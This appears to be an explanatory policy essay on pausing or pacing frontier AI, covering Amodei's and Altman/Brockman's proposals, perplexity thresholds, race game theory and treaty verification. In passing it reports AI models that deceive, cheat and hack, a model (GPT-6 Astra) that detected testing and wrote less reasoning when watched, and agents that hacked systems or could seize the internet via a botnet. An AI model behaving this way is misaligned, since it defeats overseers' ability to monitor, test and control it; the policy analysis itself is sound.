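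This is a strong objection to a halt that stops only the training of new models and then ends suddenly. Governments could avoid the leap by lifting the limit in stages, for instance by allowing one doubling at a time and requiring tests after each. They could also slow the growth of the stockpile, as Sanders's data centre bill would. But such a bill wouldn't stop the work of chip designers or mathematicians. As hardware improves, people need fewer machines to break the rules, and Bostrom warns that in the extreme case they could run dangerous models on consumer computers. A halt that doesn't also control hardware and research may therefore become impossible to enforce before scientists have met its conditions.

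Another objection is that the careful builders would stop while the careless ones carried on. The Future of Life Institute graded nine companies, and a ban that bound only American ones would stop the four best but only one of the five worst. The harm would depend on how far the four companies that carried on were behind the American ones. A pause that exempted national security could be worse still, because the work might move to the armed forces, where outsiders would see less of it and leaders could more easily misuse it.

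A law answers part of this objection because it binds careless companies as well as careful ones, but it doesn't bind companies in other countries. Sanders and Casar would have the United States seek international agreements and use export controls, but their pause would begin immediately, whether or not any other government had agreed. Acting alone is defensible if American companies are far ahead or if their work drives the race. Otherwise, it would be safer to pass the law now and bring it into force once the main rivals had accepted a similar, verifiable limit.

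The last objection is that people might never lift a halt. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but keeps deciding to wait another minute. Each year, the danger of launching would be immediate and the benefits still distant. The people in charge might also always be healthy enough to prefer waiting, even though sick people had less time. He expects competition to prevent endless delay in most cases, but a single international body that controlled every project would have no competitors. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty of unlimited duration. Bostrom notes that their plan for ending it is to genetically engineer a team of exceptionally intelligent people who would help humanity reach superintelligence safely.

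The Statement's conditions allow a halt to end in principle. But if nobody defines a "broad" consensus, a few determined sceptics could prevent one for decades, or a government in a hurry could declare that one had been reached. An expiry date would prevent permanent delay, but it would also allow a launch that nobody had shown to be safe. If a halt lapses unless lawmakers renew it, its supporters bear the burden of proof each time, whereas a halt that continues until lawmakers lift it puts that burden on the builders.

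For superintelligence the second arrangement is better, because the people who survive a halt that lasts too long can still end it. The law would be fairer to those who die during the halt if it set dates, perhaps every two years, when independent scientists had to publish their estimates of the remaining risk and how fast it was falling, and lawmakers had to vote on whether to continue. If the risk had stopped falling, lawmakers would have to admit that more waiting was adding little safety, and then either change the research or defend a ban on other grounds.

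## Can developers slow down without stopping?

People who favour pacing think developers can build a friendly AI, but only if they slow down enough for safety research to catch up. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI both took this position in 2026. Anthropic's Dario Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, but the measures he has proposed so far would probably gain only a few months.

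### From a letter to two proposals

In July 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI and other AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. "Frontier" is the industry's word for the most capable models. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* quotes the letter's central request, that governments support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The signatories asked for the means to slow down, and governments could then decide whether to use them.

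*Coordinated Pausing* (2023) had already proposed something similar. Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause some of its work and notify the others, who would pause related work too. All would resume once they had adequate precautions. The 2026 letter focused more on speed itself, because AI systems had begun to do much of the research. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, agreed that there was evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research. They were less sure of the rest of the letter's case, and recommended policies that governments would have little reason to regret whether or not it proved right.

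In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons in September for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which convinced him that agents as misaligned as those behind it, but more capable, could do catastrophic damage. He feared that within six to twelve months a group of such agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

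He proposed three steps. Each company would admit embedded evaluators, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, and governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian states. 24 Chasa's *Развитието на най-мощните модели с изкуствен интелект трябва да се забави* explains that the second step may need government help because competition law can prevent rivals from making such agreements. But The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* quotes him as saying that companies should start setting standards voluntarily, since passing laws takes time.

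Amodei also suggested that researchers could use the extra time to study models for signs of misalignment. He thinks a pause made little sense in 2023, when this would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and hack, so researchers can learn a great deal from them.

This is a good reason to think waiting is more useful now than it was, but it supports a pause as well as a slowdown. If current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", as he writes, researchers could study them for years without building better ones. His preference for pacing therefore depends on his other reasons, the benefits of AI and the danger that authoritarian states will get ahead.

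### Amodei's five principles

On 30 November Amodei published a second essay, which outlines a law with five parts:

1. Companies would have to assess the risks of a new frontier model each time they began to train it or use it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk were unacceptable.
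3. Every frontier company would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A company would have to wait before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The waiting period would be perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
5. An agency would set capability thresholds and the safety and security requirements that go with them. It would block any model that passed a threshold without meeting the requirements, even if the model posed no imminent danger.

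The fifth part is much stronger than the draft bill Anthropic promoted in October, which let a judge halt a model only if a catastrophe was imminent. Amodei also wants states free to pass stricter laws in most areas, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. He adds that obeying the law should not protect a careless company from lawsuits over the harm it causes.

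The waiting period is the most original part of Amodei's plan. He compares it to a control rod, which absorbs neutrons in a nuclear reactor to keep the chain reaction under control. In AI research, each model helps to produce the next one sooner. METR reported in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. A wait would delay this cycle and give people time to study a model before it helped to build the next one. It would probably not apply to work on alignment, security and safety.

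Amodei doesn't say what a model must be more capable than before its developer has to wait. If the comparison is with the company's own previous model, every company has to wait. If it is with the best model anyone has built, only the leader has to wait, and followers can catch up. That would narrow the leader's advantage, but builders are most tempted to cut corners when a race is close.

### What Anthropic does already

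Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days as an experiment. It has also postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of building a model, in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. The Straits Times reports that the delay let Anthropic move more people to security work and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and he will extend it if the work isn't good enough by January. He has also paused general releases of new frontier models until Anthropic is better at detecting misuse.

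He calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that no outsider saw the original date or can check whether Anthropic keeps to its 14 days. Anthropic also decides for itself which research counts as safety work. However, it had already disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in the document it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public. Tech Trenches concedes that a false statement there would carry legal risk, so it believes Anthropic did delay something.

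### Limits on how far AI may exceed people

Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal on the same day, *People must remain in control of the future*, which sets out two principles. The first is that developers should observe limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence may become, and that these limits should loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow. The second is that developers should have to show they have sufficient safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds.

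Altman and Brockman would apply the first principle even to a perfectly aligned AI, because "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control". This reasoning comes close to Sparrow's objection to kind masters. The principle is also stricter than Amodei's thresholds, which a company could pass by making its model safe enough. But Altman and Brockman don't say how to measure the distance between an AI and people. In a post that NDTV Profit (2026) reproduces, Altman calls the proposal "a high-level idea" and says society will have to decide how much smarter than people AI should be.

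The second principle is closer to a rule that a regulator could use. Altman and Brockman want the first threshold to depend on monitorability, meaning people's ability to tell what a model is doing. Developers may already have trouble meeting that standard. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. A strict monitorability rule might have prevented that release.

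### Perplexity as a yardstick

Developers need to measure a model's capability to know when it reaches a threshold. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, suggests using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. Altman and Brockman adopted his suggestion.

Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. Researchers then look at the probability it gave to the one that actually came next, and average over a text the model has not seen:

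log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pₙ) / n

Here p₁ is the probability the model gave to the first correct token, p₂ to the second, and so on for n tokens. If a model gives three correct tokens probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, its log-perplexity is about 1.03. Its perplexity is e raised to that power, or about 2.8, so its uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a log-perplexity of 0.

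The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* lists what OpenAI observed as its score fell. The middle column of this table converts each score into the typical probability of the correct token (the geometric mean), on the assumption that OpenAI uses natural logarithms:

| Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | What OpenAI saw or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
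| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 (a later model) | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | About 50% | New abilities, which nobody can yet name |

Small improvements in prediction have therefore come with large changes in what models can do. Pachocki stresses that nobody knew beforehand which abilities would appear at which score, and that OpenAI may not be testing for the next ones. He thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of advances in pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that safety research will keep up. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they have, for example, a successor to today's methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning.

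One clear advantage of measuring perplexity, rather than the computing power behind a model, is that perplexity reflects efficiency gains that improve pretraining. A limit on computing power misses efficiency gains, and a METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

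But it leaves out everything that happens after pretraining. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 have similar scores, although OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of the progress between them came from later stages of training and from teaching models to reason at length. A limit just below GPT-4's score might have blocked GPT-4.5, a larger model, but it would probably have allowed most of the far more capable models that followed.

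Pachocki acknowledges this problem and three others, which Mint's *Explained* quotes. Companies use different test texts and training data, so their scores aren't comparable. Perplexity does not correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knows the lowest possible score, since some text is unpredictable. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.99 to 0.94 would remove 13% of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half. Thresholds at equal intervals would therefore allow larger and larger leaps. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief also thinks the companies' scores can't be compared, and that researchers at Google DeepMind say a low score does not prove that a model is accurate.

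For these reasons, perplexity is better as a warning sign than as a limit. If a company's score suddenly fell, outsiders would know to look more closely, even if they couldn't compare that score with other companies' scores. OpenAI proposes using perplexity only alongside other tests.

### Who would decide

The two proposals differ most over who has the power to say no:

| | Amodei | Altman and Brockman |
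|---|---|---|
| Who sets the limits | Congress and a qualified agency | Developers, through shared standards, with society deciding how far AI may exceed people |
| What a developer must do | Wait before using a new model for research, and meet safety requirements at each threshold | Show sufficient safeguards at each threshold |
| What happens if it doesn't | The agency blocks the model | Not stated |
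| What remains open | The thresholds, and how to measure capability | The first limit, and who would check |

Altman and Brockman want shared standards so that a cautious company doesn't lose ground to a careless one, which is a good reason. But an agreement that no one enforces doesn't provide that protection. Rodriguez points out that rules OpenAI adopted in 2025 allow it to relax its safety requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If several companies adopted such a clause, a single careless company could free them all from their promises.

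Amodei's agency could prevent this, at least within the United States, but it would have to know what to measure, and Amodei has not proposed a number. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic says it prefers tests of capability without naming a concrete one. OpenAI has proposed a number but nobody to enforce it.

### How much time the measures would gain

The AI Futures Project has estimated the delays with its own model of how AI might come to automate AI research. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives the results:

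| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| A required wait of 60 to 90 days | About 2 months to the full automation of AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months to the automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| A wait of 14 days, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks and 4 weeks respectively |
| Anthropic's six-week pretraining delay | 2 to 3 days to the arrival of dangerous capabilities |

These are medians from a wide range of possible results, and Lifland stresses their uncertainty. He thinks the last figure is slightly too low. The first generously assumes that the wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Gould and Bostock (2026) estimate in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. But they use the same model as Lifland, so their result doesn't independently support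 his.

A waiting period before a company can use its new model gains little time, because research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose the old model lets the company work at twice its unaided speed, and the new one at two and a half times. During a 60-day wait, the company does 120 days' worth of unaided work instead of 150. Once it can use the new model, it makes up the missing 30 in 12 days, so the 60-day wait delays it by only 12 days. The delay is longer when each model is a bigger improvement on the last, so a waiting period slows progress most when progress is fastest.

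The pretraining delay gains even less because Anthropic continued its other research. When the run starts, its engineers can use what they learned during those six weeks. But Anthropic delayed the run mainly to protect the new model from thieves and improve its alignment, so the delay may have been worthwhile even if the model arrives only slightly later.

Even if the wait hardly delayed superintelligence, it would give people a chance to find out that a model was untrustworthy before the model helped design its successor, though fourteen days is short for that.

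### Capping research or judging safety

To slow down further, Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project would cap the computing power companies may use for AI research. Amodei would rather block models that reach a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety and security.

Amodei's approach targets the danger directly. A company that found a better way to align its models could move faster, which gives companies a reason to look for one. A cap slows careful and careless companies equally, so it doesn't reward safety.

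But somebody has to judge whether the safety work is good enough, and Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that neither scientists nor regulators know how to do this reliably. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes their warning of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval. If regulators approve a model by mistake, the rule causes no slowdown, whereas a cap still slows research when everyone is wrong about how safe the models are.

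Caps on computing power weaken as research becomes more efficient. Suppose a law fixes the computing power for AI research at today's level, and researchers learn each year to run the same experiments with half as much. After three years they could run eight times as many experiments. Lawmakers would have to keep tightening the cap, against the wishes of an industry that understood the technology better than they did. Inspectors would also have to distinguish research from ordinary service to customers, since companies can run both on the same machines.

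Caps seem the better tool for now, because regulators are more likely to count computing power correctly than to judge safety correctly. That could change if the science of assessing models improved. Lawmakers could also use both tools, capping research by default and relaxing the cap for a company that demonstrated its safety to an independent body. If that body couldn't judge whether the company was safe, the cap would stay in place. Lifland also thinks the government should have Amodei's power to block models. He expects many contested decisions, but trusts a government more than the companies to weigh risks to the public.

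### Too weak or too strong

Many critics think pacing of this kind would achieve far too little. Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI says Amodei's proposals would let the industry get "dangerously close to the line" of full self-improvement and would not stop progress from accelerating dramatically. Casar still wants a ban, and Sanders compares pacing to easing off the accelerator while driving towards a cliff. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. He would pause AI research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an international agreement.

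Mowshowitz traces this disagreement to what he calls the "operational excellence" theory of alignment. Amodei writes that with the right choices people can make the risks "very small", which makes safety largely a matter of careful work and moderate caution. If that is right, a few more months of testing and security work could be very valuable. But if researchers still lack a basic idea about how to align a superintelligence, careful work with present methods won't produce it, and nobody knows how long finding it will take.

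Charlie Bullock of the policy institute LawAI likes much of the proposal but doubts that Anthropic means it. He notes that the only federal bill the company has backed was the weak one from October. Amodei has since promised to make advocating for the five principles one of his top priorities. Bullock suggests writing a strong bill that follows the essay to test whether Anthropic will publicly support it.

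Other critics think the rules would go too far or burden the wrong people. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video company, who says that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would let incumbents shut out newcomers. He adds that Amodei worries a great deal about aligning AI but not at all about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The concern about officials is fair for any agency with the power to block models, and a defined procedure would only partly reduce it.

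Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) makes the charge more specific. Sample legislation that Anthropic circulated sets the threshold for a "frontier" model at 10²⁵ arithmetic operations in training, while the most capable models now take about 10²⁷. A company using 1% of the leaders' computing power would therefore face the same rules, although Amodei says his proposals apply entirely or mostly to frontier companies. California and New York set the threshold at 10²⁶. Lawmakers could easily fix the mismatch by choosing a higher number, or one that rises with the frontier. A 60-day wait that applied only to the leader would also be poorly suited to shutting out newcomers.

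Hot Air also objects that the law would bind American companies but not Chinese ones. The two groups of critics are partly describing the same trade-off, between gaining time and keeping the American lead. Amodei puts that lead over Chinese models at no more than six to twelve months in most cases. If a 60-to-90-day wait delays the automation of AI research by about two months, it would use up between a sixth and a third of the lead. The United States could bear that loss, but only because the measure gains so little time. A slowdown that gained Amodei's "extra year or two" would use up the whole lead or more, unless export controls on chips also held China back or China agreed to slow down too.

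## Can rival states agree on limits and check them?

Rival states could agree to limit AI development, and inspectors could probably catch a state that broke the agreement with a very large training run. A small secret project would be much harder to catch, and such projects become more dangerous as researchers learn to do more with fewer chips. So far the United States and China have agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of accidents, but neither has accepted a limit on how capable its AI may become.

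### How beliefs about control change the game

Suppose two equally capable states, A and B, each choose between racing to superintelligence and holding back. If both hold back, each scores 6. If only one races, it finishes first. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first. The loser scores 0, and the winner scores 10 if it can control its AI and 0 if it can't. These numbers are invented. Each cell gives A's average score first, then B's.

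If both states are certain that the winner could control its AI, the scores are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 10 |
| A races | 10, 0 | 5, 5 |

A does better by racing, whatever B does. It scores 10 instead of 6 if B holds back, and 5 instead of 0 if B races. B is in the same position, so both race and score 5, although each would score 6 if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who each gain by informing on the other, though both would be better off if neither talked than if both did.

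If both think the winner has only a 20% chance of keeping control, the scores are:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 6, 6 | 0, 2 |
| A races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

A should now hold back if it expects B to do the same, because 6 is better than 2. If A expects B to race, it should still race, because 1 is better than 0. This is an assurance game, in which neither state gains by cheating a partner that keeps the agreement, so each will keep it if sufficiently confident that the other will too.

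The states are no friendlier in the second game than in the first. They have only changed their estimate of p, the chance that the winner keeps control, and the game changes when p falls below 0.6. Below that point, a state should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do so is greater than:

5p / (6 − 5p)

That figure rises from 20% when p is 0.2 to 71% when p is 0.5. Partial progress on alignment can therefore make an agreement harder to reach, because winning looks more attractive while disaster is still quite likely.

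Donald Trump talks as if he were playing the first game. After meeting Xi Jinping in November 2026, he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins" (Frudd, 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'*). SI, short for "super intelligence", is his administration's name for AI in general. Xi said at the meeting that the two countries should ensure AI always remains under human control (Global Times, 2026, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations*). Public remarks are weak evidence of what leaders believe, but one confident government can spoil an agreement. If A puts p at 0.9 and B puts it at 0.2, A will race whatever B does, and B will race too if it knows this.

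Inspections can help in both games. In the first, if A cheats and B notices early enough to start racing too, A scores 5 on average instead of 10. A then does better by complying if B has more than an 80% chance of noticing in time. If both states put p at 0.8 instead of 1, a 50% chance is enough. In the assurance game, inspectors only have to convince each side that the other is holding back, not deter cheating. How good the inspectors must be therefore depends on what governments believe about alignment.

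### A treaty to stop

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, propose a treaty for governments that have come to fear losing control of AI. They work at MIRI and argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also paused but no other country did, the next developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. Under the treaty, the two countries would therefore lead a coalition that tried to bring in every other state.

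The draft sets limits on the number of arithmetic operations that developers may use to train a new model:

- Above 10²⁴ operations, training is illegal.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers need approval and inspectors monitor the work.
- Below 10²², anyone may train a model without asking.

The ceiling is low. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in early 2025, took about four times as many operations as the ceiling allows, and training today's leading models takes about a thousand times the limit. People could keep using the models they already had.

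Scher and colleagues would also ban research that leads towards superintelligence or makes the treaty harder to verify. They call such bans "normally a bad idea", but without one the limits on training would soon have little effect. The draft lets people keep up to 16 H100s, powerful Nvidia AI chips, outside monitored sites. If each chip does about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 16 of them would take two years to do 10²⁴ operations. But the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling by a factor of three each year. If that continues for three more years, the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in under four weeks.

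A single discovery can also save years of work. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the operations needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress.

A state that broke the rules would first face diplomatic pressure and sanctions. If those failed, members could "disrupt, slow, or impede" its work by other means, much as in the theory of deterrence by sabotage. The restrictions might last for decades. They could end once researchers had a several-year record of solving alignment problems and agreed that their methods worked on a superintelligence. Another condition Scher and colleagues suggest is a development project that the whole world could monitor.

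They concede that under the treaty people would lose useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and industry and financial markets would suffer. The powers to track chips and researchers could also help an authoritarian government. But they argue that the present course is worse, because whoever controlled an aligned superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people, could have unrivalled power.

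This reply is strong if somebody will otherwise build a superintelligence soon. But the treaty would also concentrate power, since the United States and China would initially be the only members of its Executive Council. Scher and colleagues design the inspections on the assumption that the two governments distrust each other, but they say less about why other countries should trust the two acting together.

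The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues mainly restricts training. It assumes that AI cannot yet do much of the work of AI research, and they warn that if it could, governments would also have to control how people use existing models. AI now looks close to that point, judging by METR's findings at Anthropic. Anyone still running today's agents could use them for the research the treaty forbids, and inspectors who checked only for new training would miss it.

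### A plan to reach 2040 slowly

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario intended as a recommendation rather than a prediction. Its writers think that without decisive action, companies would build a superintelligence in 2030. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments intervene, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead.

Under Plan A, computing power keeps growing while the governments deliberately slow the discovery of better algorithms. Researchers have to make their ideas fully public, so outsiders can judge whether a new system is safe. Publication also spreads capability among many companies and countries, so that no builder gets far ahead.

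Plan A and the draft treaty share the aim of a verified deal between the United States and China, but they differ on almost everything else:

| | Draft treaty | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | No superintelligence until it is safe, perhaps for decades | Superintelligence in 2040 instead of 2030 |
| Computing power | A hard limit on each new training run | Keeps growing |
| Research | Illegal if it leads towards superintelligence | Slower, and open to the public |
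| Implied view of alignment | Very hard, so a short pause may not be enough | Ten more years could be enough |
| Protection against bad governments | Each of the two powers checks the other | Many builders, and a public that can see the research |

Commenting on the AI Futures Project's LessWrong announcement, one reader explains Plan A's schedule by saying that its writers expect the treaty to collapse eventually. Slowing down would then be worthwhile only if alignment research advances faster than the rest of AI before the collapse. A ten-year plan is more politically realistic than a ban that must hold for decades, but it leaves only a decade to solve alignment, and nobody knows how hard that is. Another reader thinks people may be further from aligning a superintelligence than the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, and if so, ten years would make little difference.

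The sharpest disagreement is over publishing research. One critic expects open research to produce an algorithm efficient enough to run a superintelligence on modest hardware. He wants advanced AI research restricted to people with security clearance, criminal penalties for leaks, and American and Chinese officials permanently stationed in each other's laboratories. A member of the Plan A team replies that this secrecy would make it harder for the public to assess the risks, but is open to the idea if governments become willing and can limit the damage.

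A third participant asks what would stop the two governments from cheating. If only they knew of a very efficient algorithm, each could secretly run many superintelligences of its own. The critic concedes that he would still put the probability of extinction within three years at 95%. He sees secrecy mainly as a way to delay the discovery. Someone who fears the two governments more than thousands of careless builders has reason to prefer openness to secrecy.

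Plan A also lets computing power accumulate, so the discovery of a much better algorithm could cause a sudden leap in AI capabilities. A member of Lightcone, the organisation that runs LessWrong and helped to produce Plan A, prefers a variant that restricts the supply of chips and thereby slows progress in algorithms. He thinks this alone would gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. The variant is also more practical, because inspectors can count chips more reliably than they can suppress ideas.

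Plan A's writers also describe a more drastic option, Plan S, which one of them says "might even be better than Plan A". Its supporters hope to gain more than 25 years, and one wants to use the time to raise human intelligence. The Plan A writer replies that raising everyone's intelligence is very unlikely even within 60 years, and that a few enhanced people might race faster.

### Counting chips

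Both plans depend on verification. In June 2026 Anthropic called for a verifiable option to pause, which would not commit anyone to pausing. Four months earlier, it had dropped its own promise to pause because rivals might carry on. A way to check on those rivals would remove part of that excuse.

Scher and colleagues would have inspectors work in four ways:

1. Find the chips that already exist. Investigators would combine sales records, compulsory reports, electricity use, intelligence and tips from whistleblowers. They could also make challenge inspections, which are visits to sites that they suspect but nobody has declared.
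2. Track new chips from the factory. This is feasible because only a few companies can make advanced AI chips or the machines that produce them.
3. Watch what the chips do. Owners would have to keep more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, in monitored facilities, where inspectors would tell ordinary use of a model from the training of a new one.
4. Question the people. Perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to advance the research, so inspectors could interview them and offer protection to those who report violations.

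Large projects are hard to hide. A model that takes 10²⁷ operations to train, like today's leading ones, would require about 32,000 H100 chips running for a year. Those chips would cost about $1 billion at 2025 prices and use tens of megawatts of electricity.

Inspectors could check a declared site by examining only a sample of its work. Suppose a data centre keeps a record of each hour's work, and 1% of the records are false. If inspectors pick 300 at random and repeat the work to see whether the results match, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The owner can't tell which records they will choose, so even a little cheating is risky.

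Whistleblowers can reveal sites that aren't in the sample. If a secret project employs 500 people and each has an independent 0.5% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is about 92%. In a country where reporting means a long prison sentence, each person's chance might be a tenth of that, and the chance of at least one report would fall to about 22%. Whistleblowing would therefore reveal more about the United States than about China, so China would have less to fear from signing.

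### What inspectors could miss

The main danger is undeclared chips. If the world had ten million H100s and inspectors found 99% of them, the missing 100,000 could still train a model as large as today's leading ones in under four months. Scher and colleagues argue that the risk depends on the number of hidden chips rather than their share of the total.

Chips might one day report their own activity in a way their owners can't falsify, so inspectors would need fewer visits and see fewer secrets. But Scher and colleagues say these methods are at an early stage and that owners could evade them if nobody knew where the chips were. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the machines. Few governments would happily give a rival's inspectors that access in buildings where their own intelligence services may be customers.

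Inspections also cannot stop a state that cheats openly. It could expel the inspectors and start training on chips it already owns, leaving other states perhaps only months to respond. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them could extend that time to a decade or more, according to Scher and colleagues, but people would lose the AI they use now. Scher's team chose the more permissive version as a compromise and admits it may not have found the best balance.

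### Is it like controlling nuclear weapons?

Nuclear inspectors also watch a scarce ingredient. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the International Atomic Energy Agency keeps accounts of both. Secret sites are harder to check than declared ones. Before the Gulf War of 1991, the agency regularly inspected Iraq's declared nuclear facilities but missed its secret weapons programme. Governments later agreed to give the agency wider access.

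Chips are harder to control than uranium in most respects. The computing power needed to train a model of a given ability shrinks by two-thirds each year as designers get better, while the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't shrink at anything like that rate. Millions of people use AI chips every day, whereas ordinary businesses have no use for weapons-grade uranium. A trained model is also a file that someone can copy, so bombing the data centre that produced it may achieve nothing.

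Nuclear treaties could also survive a small amount of cheating. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear forces until it expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads. If Russia had hidden ten more, the United States could still have retaliated, so Russia would have gained little. But a single hidden superintelligence might be decisive. AI inspectors would therefore have to be more reliable than nuclear inspectors to provide the same reassurance, and at present they would probably be less reliable.

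The ban on research resembles biological arms control more than nuclear arms control. Small teams can work on dangerous microbes in ordinary laboratories, and the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 created no body to carry out inspections. The Soviet Union joined the convention and secretly ran an enormous weapons programme for years. That history is a strong reason to doubt any agreement that depends mainly on researchers' promises not to study something.

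AI is easier to check than both in one respect, as long as large training runs still matter. A laboratory can hide a flask and an army can hide a warhead in a lorry, but tens of thousands of chips running for months need a large building and a power supply. A treaty covering only the largest projects would be much easier to verify than either of the two plans, and it could stop the most obvious form of racing while governments learned how to check the rest.

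### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September 2026 as part of their trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). When Xi visited Washington later that month, they agreed to hold another round in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents (Xinhua, *Urgent*, 2026).

Such a channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In the Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asks what would happen if runaway AI agents broke into sensitive American or Chinese systems, much as OpenAI's agents hacked an Australian government data portal. It is unclear how either government would convince the other that it hadn't ordered the attack. The investor Stephen Wu adds that the channel's value will depend on what counts as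 an incident and who answers at each end.

But a warning system doesn't limit what either side can build. The United States and the Soviet Union set up their hotline in 1963 and didn't agree to limit their long-range missiles until 1972. If AI diplomacy took as long, the first limits would come in 2035, five years after the AI Futures Project expects a superintelligence to arrive if nobody acts.

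Before Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the two sides to share their best methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing these methods would be useful groundwork for an agreement on safety thresholds, which needs tests that both sides accept.

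After the meeting, Bessent announced that the two leaders had agreed to always involve humans in military decisions that use AI. The agreement appears in no written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. It would also be very hard to verify, since an inspector can count chips but can't easily tell whether an officer considered a machine's recommendation or just approved it.

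The next round of the dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Three days before that date, Gilad Abiri (2026) wrote in Caixin that it was still planned for that month, and suggested that the two countries next discuss what developers must do before they release a system. It is unclear whether the round took place. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen, but a conversation between leaders can't replace detailed work on testing.

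The two countries continue to compete over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including those Chinese customers rent in foreign data centres. Bessent said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China was ordering few of the chips it could still buy and trying to develop its own supply, though he thought it was many years behind.

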